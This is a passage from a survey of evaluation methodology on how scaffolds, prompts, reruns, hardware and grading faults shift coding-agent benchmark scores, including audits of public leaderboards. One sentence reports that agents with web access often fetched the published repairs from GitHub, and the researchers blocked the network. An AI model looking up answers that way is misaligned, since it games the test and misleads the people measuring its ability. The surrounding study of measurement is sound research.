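The two Shandong University researchers tested seven models, from the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, file tools and automatic compression of old messages, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 445 others. The researchers reran every model at least once with nothing changed, and used the variation between identical runs as the baseline for judging differences between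 scaffolds.

Liu and Han count "flips", tasks passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model and scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, or about six tasks. Changing the scaffold also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%.

Equal flip rates don't prove equal pass rates, because six flips in the same direction would move the score by 13 points, while three in each direction would leave it unchanged. Liu and Han therefore checked whether one scaffold was reliably better on particular tasks. Using the two Qwen models, they took the tasks on which two scaffolds' results differed in both of two runs. The same scaffold passed both times on 5 tasks, and the passing scaffold changed on 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model passed both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

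On the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, averaged over four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). The intervals for single models were wider, but eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds had 90% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero.

A single run can show a significant difference between scaffolds that is not significant when runs are combined. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

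Two differences were larger than the noise, one against OpenCode and one in its favor. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 of its attempts, the model hit the limit on the length of a single response, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

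Costs varied more than scores. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. For GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code resends its system prompt and tool definitions at every step, and they take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent isn't always cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the extra steps cancelled the saving.

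Reruns matter even more when there are fewer tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* also ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o's score differed by as much as 26.7 points, or four tasks, between scaffolds. Repeating one unchanged configuration moved its score by 13.3 points. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests engineering design, compared two scaffolds for each of two models on 16 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 improved on eight tasks and got worse on five when it moved from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent. Each configuration ran only once per task, so there is no way to tell how many of those changes a rerun with the same scaffold would have produced.

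### Small and unresolved effects

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a model solves more tasks in its own company's scaffold, as many developers assume. The tests used private tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's scaffold, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's, and both ran in deepagents, a vendor-neutral scaffold. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted the same 80 tasks twice.

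Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5), and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9). With Opus, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse on the 61 repository tasks but 23.7 points better on the 19 programming-contest problems. A test for a difference between the two groups gave p = 0.003, but Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to test. The 80 tasks included all 24 on which the two companies' own set-ups had disagreed during screening. These were 30% of the final set but 9% of the original 256, so the averages don't describe the full collection.

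Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They ran each scaffold once with each of two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. The scaffolds' pass rates, in that order, were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax. With MiniMax, the difference between Goose and OpenCode was −8 points, with a 95% interval of −18 to 0. The pass rates are slightly uncertain because the paper's breakdown of outcomes shows one or two fewer successes in four of the six combinations. For example, the breakdown shows 17 successes for Goose with MiniMax, which would be 34% rather than 38%.

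The paper's main finding is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev mention as a possible factor, may explain a good part of this gap. Goose's reported total with Qwen works out to roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or about 700 per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that should be sending its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn.

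Newer models show the same mixture of small and large differences. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents long chains of successive requests on the same code project. On 58 chains, it compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds for each of four models. None of the fuller scaffolds completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. Seven of the twelve intervals for the difference included zero, but GLM-5.3-Flash did clearly worse in all three fuller scaffolds, by as much as 29 points. It also broke existing features more often with the richer tool sets. HarnessTax, a Berkeley study described in Dickson's *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (2026), ran seven models in three scaffolds on 60 tasks, three times each. The scaffold shifted pass rates by only a few points.

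### An interval that includes zero does not show equivalence

Arjmandi's two intervals both include zero. For Opus 4.8, the results are compatible with Anthropic's scaffold being anywhere from 10 points worse to 7 points better, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to settle most arguments about which model is ahead.

To show that two scaffolds are equivalent, the evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the claim. Two one-sided tests follow. One asks whether the data rule out a difference at or above the upper margin, and the other whether they rule out a difference at or below the lower margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the scaffolds equivalent within that margin. Usually this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside it. With a margin of 5 points, the studies above give all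 the possible outcomes:

| Comparison | Difference in points (interval) | Includes zero? | All within ±5? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent, mean of four models (Liu and Han) | +0.2 (90%: −0.9 to +1.2) | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| The same, Claude Opus 5.5 only (Liu and Han) | +2.0 (90%: +0.4 to +3.9) | No | Yes | Perhaps a real difference, but a small one |
| Anthropic's scaffold minus deepagents, Opus 4.8 (Arjmandi) | −1.25 (95%: −10.0 to +7.5) | Yes | No | Unresolved |
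| Goose minus OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 (Vats and Golev) | −8.0 (95%: −18.0 to 0.0) | Just | No | Unresolved |
| mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode, Qwen3.8-27B (Liu and Han) | +9.2 (90%: +6.1 to +12.3) | No | No | Different |

Narrowing the two 95% intervals to 90% would not bring either within the margin.

The right margin depends on the claim. If model A leads model B by 3 points, a margin of 5 is too wide, because a change of scaffold could move scores by less than 5 points and still reverse the lead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* preregistered a margin of 2 points.

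An average over models can also hide how much more a scaffold helps some models than others. This model-scaffold interaction is what matters when comparing models. In the first row of the table, the average is close to zero because Claude Code was 1.8 and 1.4 points worse than mini-SWE-agent for the two Qwen models and 1.6 and 2.0 points better for DeepSeek and Opus. Switching to Claude Code would therefore widen Opus's measured lead over Qwen3.6 by nearly 4 points. The evidence that the scaffold's effect really differs between models is borderline (p = 0.06), but equivalence on average doesn't rule out such a difference.

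### Prompt wording, tools and hardware

Evidence on prompt wording is thinner. In Epoch AI's gpt-oss test, changing the prompt and temperature moved scores by up to 6 points, about as much as chance did. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) is a preregistered test of coding instructions inspired by the philosopher Karl Popper. Its controls include meaningless text of the same length, to separate the effect of the instructions' content from that of a longer prompt. One comparison, on 164 problems with the very small model Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, found a gain of 2.4 points (95% interval −4.3 to +9.2). The paper had set 5 points as the smallest gain of interest, and it describes this result as unconfirmed because the interval still includes such a gain. In another comparison, the interval's upper limit was 4.3 points, which excludes a 5-point gain.

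Those are short programming problems, and a prompt could matter either more or less in a task that takes a hundred steps. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the effect of a prompt depends on the scaffold and the level of reasoning effort. Paraphrasing a prompt may therefore make no difference in one scaffold but matter in another.

Liu and Han tested the effect of tools by removing features from Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks whether they removed the file-editing tools, removed the shell, or went back to a release from a year earlier. A strong model can evidently work around a missing tool, at least on software repair, but 45 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

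Internet access had a far greater effect on what the benchmark measured. In early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

The list of tools also doesn't show which ones the agent used. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) had agents carry out the same six operations on one repository, with seven scaffolds, five models and two kinds of tool interface. It recorded every call and found that agents often didn't use the tools they had been given. An evaluator comparing two tool sets should check the logs before attributing a difference in scores, or the lack of one, to the tools.

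Hardware alone can change a score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest held each task to its specified memory and processor allowance, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01), and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%.

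Extra resources up to about three times the specified allowance mostly prevented crashes and hardly moved the score. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. Loosening the limits therefore shifts the advantage from models that write lean code to models that use heavy tools. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only about 1.5 points.

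### Why the scaffold results differ

Some comparisons include a scaffold that barely works with the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the scaffold OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the tasks) and 73.4% with a full one, using the same model. That 54-point gap is larger than any difference between scaffolds described above, and it comes from the adapter rather than the scaffold's design. OpenCode's trouble with long responses is a milder case of the same problem. Large spreads are to be expected when a study includes many scaffolds without checking each one with each model.

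Scaffolds also matter more when the model's context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one scaffold. The first sent the model the full conversation. The second shortened old tool results as the context window filled and intervened when the model got stuck. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks and the first solved 43, a difference of 17 percentage points. With a wide window, the two had similar scores on the same benchmark. Most frontier models have large windows, so this effect should appear mainly on very long tasks.

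Reasoning settings may have a similar role. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a scaffold that forces the model to plan could make up for some of the missing reasoning. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for one small model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose 2 to 3 points in the two fuller scaffolds. This fits the explanation, but the 11-point drop is only five tasks out of 45.

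How far a scaffold can move a score depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. A scaffold that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of success lifts a model from 50% to 60%, but lifts one that starts at 95% only to 96.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of tasks in every scaffold, and their scores varied between scaffolds by 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points. The score of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points. On the 51 tasks labelled hard, Inkling solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a gap of 22 points. Kimi K3 solved 41 and 45, a gap of 8. A small spread near the top of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much the scaffold would matter on harder work.

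This may also explain the disagreement about whether scaffolds matter more for weaker or stronger models. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Harness-Bench found that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold, and the results for Inkling and GLM-5.3-Flash agree. Starace had predicted the same, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested, gained the most on the harder GAIA questions when crashed attempts were left out. On CORE-Bench Hard, newer Claude models also gained more from Claude Code than older ones did. A scaffold can help most when the tasks are at the edge of a model's ability, and which model is at that edge depends on the benchmark.

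Training a model in one scaffold can make its score depend on that scaffold. *DCAS* (2026), which studies how agents trained in one scaffold perform in others, notes that papers usually report a model's score in the scaffold it was trained on. According to Liu and Han's summary of the results, such models lost up to 29 points in other scaffolds, while the scores of models without that training changed much less. Evaluators rarely know which scaffolds a frontier model was trained in, so it may score higher in its developer's scaffold for reasons that a list of the scaffold's features would not show.

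Sample size also limits which differences a test can detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page lists the model Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, which has 101 financial-modelling tasks. Those scores correspond to 16 tasks and 8 tasks. Treating the two as independent samples gives an interval of about −1 to 17 points for the difference, which includes zero.

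Reporting the gap between the best and worst scaffold adds to the problem, because the expected gap grows with the number of scaffolds even if all are equally good. If rerun variation alone gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected gap is about 3.5 points with five scaffolds and 4.6 with ten. That could explain much of the 4.9-point spread that Liu and Han quote for five scaffolds on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, but not a spread of 27 points. On the same benchmark, twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points.

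Finally, some studies estimate how much of the total variation in scores comes from the scaffold, rather than how far the scaffold can move one model's score. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 143 runs of coding agents and attributed 82–93% of the variation in ability to the model, 4–14% to the scaffold and 2–6% to particular pairings of the two. These shares depend on which models are in the data. The model's share will be large if the models range from very weak to very strong, while the same scaffold effects would make up a much larger share among models of similar ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that how consistently scaffolds rank models also depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models identically, it estimates 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, though the interval for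 the latter is very wide (0.004 to 0.58).

### Which choices to vary first

The largest effects come from a poor adapter, a response limit that cuts the model off, or access to the published answers. An evaluator should fix these faults rather than treat them as variations to test. Running a short pilot with every model in every scaffold, then checking why attempts ended, would catch most of them.

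Of the legitimate alternatives, a multiverse analysis should vary the scaffold first, using at least one minimal scaffold and one fuller one. The developer's own scaffold is worth including when the model may have trained in it. Comparing scaffolds will be most informative on tasks that the models solve about half the time. Context limits should be varied next if the tasks are long enough to fill the window, as should memory and processor limits if agents have to compile programs or install large packages. For ordinary software repair, the evidence so far gives less reason to spend money on testing different file-editing tools or paraphrased prompts.

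An evaluator testing a claim that rules out a capability should try settings in a different order, starting with those most likely to raise the score, such as the developer's scaffold, a larger context window and generous hardware. This applies even if those settings made little difference to other models. One risk is that some models get less effort than others. Starace notes that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest.

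Whichever choices the evaluator varies, at least one specification per model needs a rerun for comparison.

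## Designing the runs within a budget

Even a modest grid takes thousands of runs. If an evaluator compares two models under four scaffolds, three prompts and two tool sets, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications for each model. Running each specification three times with both models on 50 tasks takes 24 × 3 × 2 × 50 = 7,200 runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. At that rate, this grid would cost about $13,000. Costs vary widely by benchmark. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench averaged $13, while one on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web averaged more than $450. The researchers did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

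Analysis choices add nothing to this cost, so three scoring rules and two ways of treating crashed runs could turn the 24 specifications into 144. To make such analyses possible later, the evaluator should store the full transcript of every run, the files the agent left behind, the token count at each step and the reason the run ended. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so anyone can apply a new scoring rule to them.

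### Crossing the choices on shared tasks

In a crossed design, every model attempts the same tasks under every specification. If each scaffold had its own 50 tasks, one scaffold could look better just because its tasks were easier. In the leaderboard data discussed below, differences between tasks in the same benchmark account for about 33% of the variation in outcomes, and lasting differences between models account for about 3%. Using the same tasks throughout removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison and lets the evaluator compare two models task by task.

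Running the specifications in random order is safer than finishing one scaffold before starting the next. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep the same name. An evaluator who runs the scaffolds one after another could mistake such a replacement for a scaffold effect.

A full crossing also shows whether choices interact. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the information in the prompt, the handling of reasoning, the instructions to check answers, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. These choices combined into 432 specifications, and running each one five times on four tasks took 8,640 runs. Extra time raised the average score of finished runs with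 the largest model but lowered it with the two smaller models, though more of their runs finished. An evaluator who changed one choice at a time from a fixed starting configuration would have found only one of these effects, depending on the model in that configuration.

A full crossing, which runs every combination of options, soon exceeds the budget. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) switches three tools on and off, which takes 2³ = 8 specifications. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does the same with five scaffold components and needs 32. Each further component would double the number.

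### Running part of the grid

An evaluator who can't run every combination can run a carefully chosen fraction. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions to a coding scaffold: a document search, a validity check that the agent has to pass before finishing, the same check as an optional tool, and a page of notes drawn from earlier tasks. They ran only the eight of the 16 possible combinations that have an even number of additions switched on. Each addition is on in four of these combinations and off in the other four, and within each group of four, every other addition is on in exactly two.

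The four combinations with document search averaged 0.880 on a scale of similarity to a reference file, and the four without it averaged 0.917. Search therefore lowered the score by 0.037 on average, an estimate that uses all eight combinations. Comparing the basic scaffold with and without search would have used only two results.

The drawback is that some interactions can't be told apart. Whenever search and the compulsory check are both on or both off, so are the optional check and the notes. If search worked badly with the compulsory check, the results would look the same as if the optional check worked badly with the notes. Running one of the missing combinations gives a partial test for interactions. Ho and colleagues added the one with everything except search. Adding up the separate effects predicts a score of 0.923. The actual score was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 over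 three runs, so the difference was within the noise.

Random sampling is simpler when the grid has hundreds of specifications or when some choices have many options. Its precision depends on how many specifications the evaluator draws and hardly on the size of the grid. If model A leads in 80% of 1,000 specifications, a random sample of 50 will estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points. Both models have to run under the same 50 specifications.

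Neither random sampling nor a fractional design suits a rule-out claim, which depends on the highest credible result. A random sample of 50 specifications out of 1,000 has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten best, and a fractional design may leave out the best combination.

### Repeating runs or adding tasks

The best number of repeats depends on what else the money could buy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

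variance of the score = (B + W/R)/N

Here N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. B is the variance in success probability between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task reduces only the W term, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

The agent from the first section solved 40% of 50 tasks, with a standard error of 7 points. If B is 0.16 and W is 0.08, running every task three times would reduce the standard error from 6.9 points to 6.1. Spending the same money on 150 tasks, each attempted once, would reduce it to 4.0. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also finds that, with a fixed number of runs, using more tasks with fewer attempts each gives the smallest variance.

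Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs of each. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. But these were single-answer problems at a low temperature, and agents on long tasks can be much less consistent. In Wiedmann and colleagues' study, 42% of specifications finished in some of their five runs but not in others. Even among serious attempts, 54% of the variance in scores came from rerunning the same specification. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing specifications. That advice fits their design, which looked at each task separately and so could not average out the noise by adding tasks.

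The formula also assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to new tasks. If the evaluator only wants to know which of two scaffolds does better on these particular 50 tasks, B drops out and repeated runs help much more. With W at 0.08, running each task three times instead of once cuts the standard error of each score from 4.0 points to 2.3.

Writing and checking a new task also costs money. If this costs c times as much as one run, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of repeats per task is √(c × W/B). In the example, five repeats would be best if a new task cost 50 times as much as a run. Unused tasks in an existing benchmark don't add this cost, so an evaluator should normally attempt every task once before repeating any.

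Applied to the 7,200-run grid, these ideas allow two large cuts:

1. Run every specification once instead of three times, and rerun only two specifications per model twice more to measure rerun variation. That takes 2,400 + 400 = 2,800 runs.
2. Run half of the 24 specifications, pairing each scaffold with each prompt once and alternating the two tool sets like the colours on a chessboard. That takes 1,200 + 400 = 1,600 runs, or about $3,000 at the average price above.

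The smaller design still tests all four scaffolds, but with 150 first runs per scaffold and model instead of 900 runs. An apparent effect of the tools could now come from particular pairings of scaffold and prompt. Doubling the number of tasks to 100 would raise the total to 3,200 runs, still less than half the original.

### Generalizability theory

The evaluator could also spend the savings on more scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, gives a way to compare the options. An examination board wants students' marks to reflect ability rather than the choice of questions or examiners, so it estimates how much each contributes to the variation in marks. It can then calculate whether more questions or more examiners would help more. In agent evaluations, models correspond to students, tasks to questions and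 scaffolds to examiners.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues apply the theory to agent leaderboards in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They model the log-odds that an agent solves a task as a sum of effects and estimate the variance of each one. Four of these variances determine how well an evaluation ranks models:

- The model variance measures how much models differ when averaged over all tasks and scaffolds. This is the signal.
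- The model-by-task variance is large if different models are good at different tasks.
- The model-by-scaffold variance is large if different models do well in different scaffolds.
- The residual covers everything else, including rerun variation. In this kind of statistical model it has a fixed value of π²/3, or about 3.29.

If every model attempts n tasks in each of s scaffolds, the reliability of the ranking is

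model / (model + model-by-task/n + model-by-scaffold/s + residual/(n × s))

where each name stands for its variance. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores that unlimited tasks and scaffolds would give. The average effect of a scaffold doesn't appear in the formula, because a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged.

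Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.29, and the budget allows 200 runs per model:

| Design | Model-by-task term | Model-by-scaffold term | Residual term | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scaffold, 200 tasks | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.016 | 0.66 |
| 2 scaffolds, 100 tasks | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.78 |
| 4 scaffolds, 50 tasks | 0.020 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.86 |
| 10 scaffolds, 20 tasks | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.90 |

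With one scaffold, nearly all the error comes from the model-by-scaffold term, which extra tasks can't reduce. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability only to 1/1.5 = 0.67. Using four scaffolds instead of one takes no more runs and raises reliability to 0.86. If the effects are normally distributed, the measured order of two randomly chosen models would then be right about 88% of the time instead of 80%. Ten scaffolds would raise reliability slightly more, but the formula leaves out the work of connecting each scaffold to the benchmark and checking that it functions.

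### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues took most of their data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs agents through common software and records their costs. Its nine benchmarks cover web browsing and general assistance, scientific computing, programming and airline customer service. Most have one general-purpose scaffold and one or two built for the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues began with nine models. The dataset that Hardy and colleagues analysed has 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

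In the original HAL results, the specialised scaffold beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so the better scaffold depended on the model (a model-scaffold interaction).

For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably the existing data rank models, how far unlimited extra tasks would help, and how reliably the data rank fixed systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold:

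| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Fixed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
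| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The two kinds of reliability differ so much because a fixed system includes its scaffold. Differences between scaffolds count as signal when comparing systems, but the interaction between model and scaffold counts as error when comparing models. A company choosing a finished product could therefore trust a ranking on Online Mind2Web that gives almost no information about the models. By the same normal approximation as before, a reliability of 0.148 means that the measured order of two random models is right about 63% of the time.

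Adding tasks would barely help. The largest gain would be 0.097, on τ-bench. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and an infinite number would add 0.005.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between models' scores in two different scaffolds on the same tasks. With the invented variances above and 50 tasks, it would be 0.64. The estimates quoted in the previous section, 0.151 for Online Mind2Web and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, are the lowest and highest of the nine. Even the CORE-Bench Hard estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.631 to 0.947.

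If the claim is about general agentic ability, spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. As a check, the researchers repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random. The rankings from these samples had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same only 83% of the time.

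Rankings can be reliable even when scores are not, because a harder set of tasks or a weaker scaffold can lower every model's score without changing their order. Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several the reliability of the scores was near zero. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to support a claim that a model is above or below a fixed threshold.

### How far to trust these estimates

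Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are very few for estimating a variance, and most models did not run in all of them. USACO has 14 pairings of model and scaffold for 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models ran in both. The estimates of model-by-scaffold variance for those benchmarks therefore come largely from the statistical model's prior assumptions. Pooling the benchmarks helps only a little, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

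Crossing the choices more fully doesn't solve the problem if each choice still has few options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a similar analysis with four scaffolds and four benchmarks. Its reliability estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be useless or very good.

The formula also treats the scaffolds as a random sample from a population, but HAL's designers mostly paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark. Those two may differ more than two good general-purpose scaffolds would, so the results may exaggerate the interaction. The τ-bench data also include a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues dropped from their analysis because its worked examples came from the benchmark.

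Reliability, like the shares of variation in the previous section, depends on which models are in the data, and it would be lower for frontier models of similar ability. High reliability also doesn't show that the scores are right. CORE-Bench Hard ranks models the most reliably of the nine benchmarks, yet Princeton University's *HAL* reports that the project declared it solved after only a change of scaffold and the correction of some grading errors.

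The case for adding scaffolds therefore depends on the model-by-scaffold variance, which existing data measure poorly. If this variance were 0.05 instead of 0.5 in the worked example, one scaffold with 200 tasks would give a reliability of 0.93, and four scaffolds with 50 tasks would give 0.95. Software repair may be closer to this low-variance case, since Liu and Han found only small differences between scaffolds, while Online Mind2Web looks more like the original example. An evaluator can get a rough idea of the variance beforehand by running all the models in three or four scaffolds on about 20 tasks, with some reruns, and checking whether the gaps between models change between scaffolds by more than rerun variation would explain.

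## Checking that each specification measured what it was meant to

Two specifications can give different scores because one of them is broken. If half of a scaffold's answers never reach the scorer, its low scores look like evidence that the result depends on the scaffold. The evaluator has to find such faults before pooling the results, because a median or a specification curve doesn't distinguish broken specifications from working ones.

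Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal whether it measured what it was meant to. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an answer key that included a requirement missing from the question. The faulty key created a difference in scores between AI companies' models, and running the same scorer again would have reproduced that difference exactly.

### Errors in two public leaderboards

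*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), by the Liu of Liu and Han, used only published files to audit HAL and the leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Nine models ran HAL's airline customer service tasks in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. The Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose scaffolds do badly at specialised work.

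The accuracy gap between the Generalist and Tool-Calling came from the grading. The benchmark scores a conversation only when it formally ends, which happens if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, usually without the simulated customer sending the stop signal. In those cases the scorer never ran, and HAL stored the conversation as a failure. The scorer ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu applied the benchmark's scoring rule to the unscored conversations, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling.

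Most of that rise came from read-only tasks, which an agent passes as long as it changes nothing in the database. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. These gains are more convincing because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed conversations.

The fault affected some models more than others, so it also looked like a model-scaffold interaction. In the published scores, o3 was 29 points lower with the Generalist than with Tool-Calling, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 4 points higher. After the regrading, o3 was 11 points lower with the Generalist and Claude was 11 points higher. The reliability estimate for τ-bench in the previous section rests largely on HAL's data, so it may partly reflect this fault.

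HAL's reported costs were also wrong, because its logging software recorded some model calls at two levels and the cost calculation added both. Liu found exactly doubled usage in 70 of 134 runs and correct usage in 46. One Claude Opus 4.1 run appears at $149.98 instead of $74.99. Because the error affected some runs and not others, it changes which agents look like good value. Reported costs were 36.5% too high across the audited runs, so the HAL prices used earlier to estimate the cost of running a grid may also be too high.

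The largest error was in τ²-bench, which lets users rescore saved runs with newer code. The rescoring command uses the agent's name to rebuild the right environment. Four files of telecom tasks came from a closely related agent whose name the command didn't recognise, so it left out the simulated customer's tools. Every recorded call to those tools then failed, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and the final scores looked ordinary.

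HAL's maintainers confirmed the faults in their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but by early November 2026 they hadn't changed the published numbers.

### Scaffolds that did the work or contained the answers

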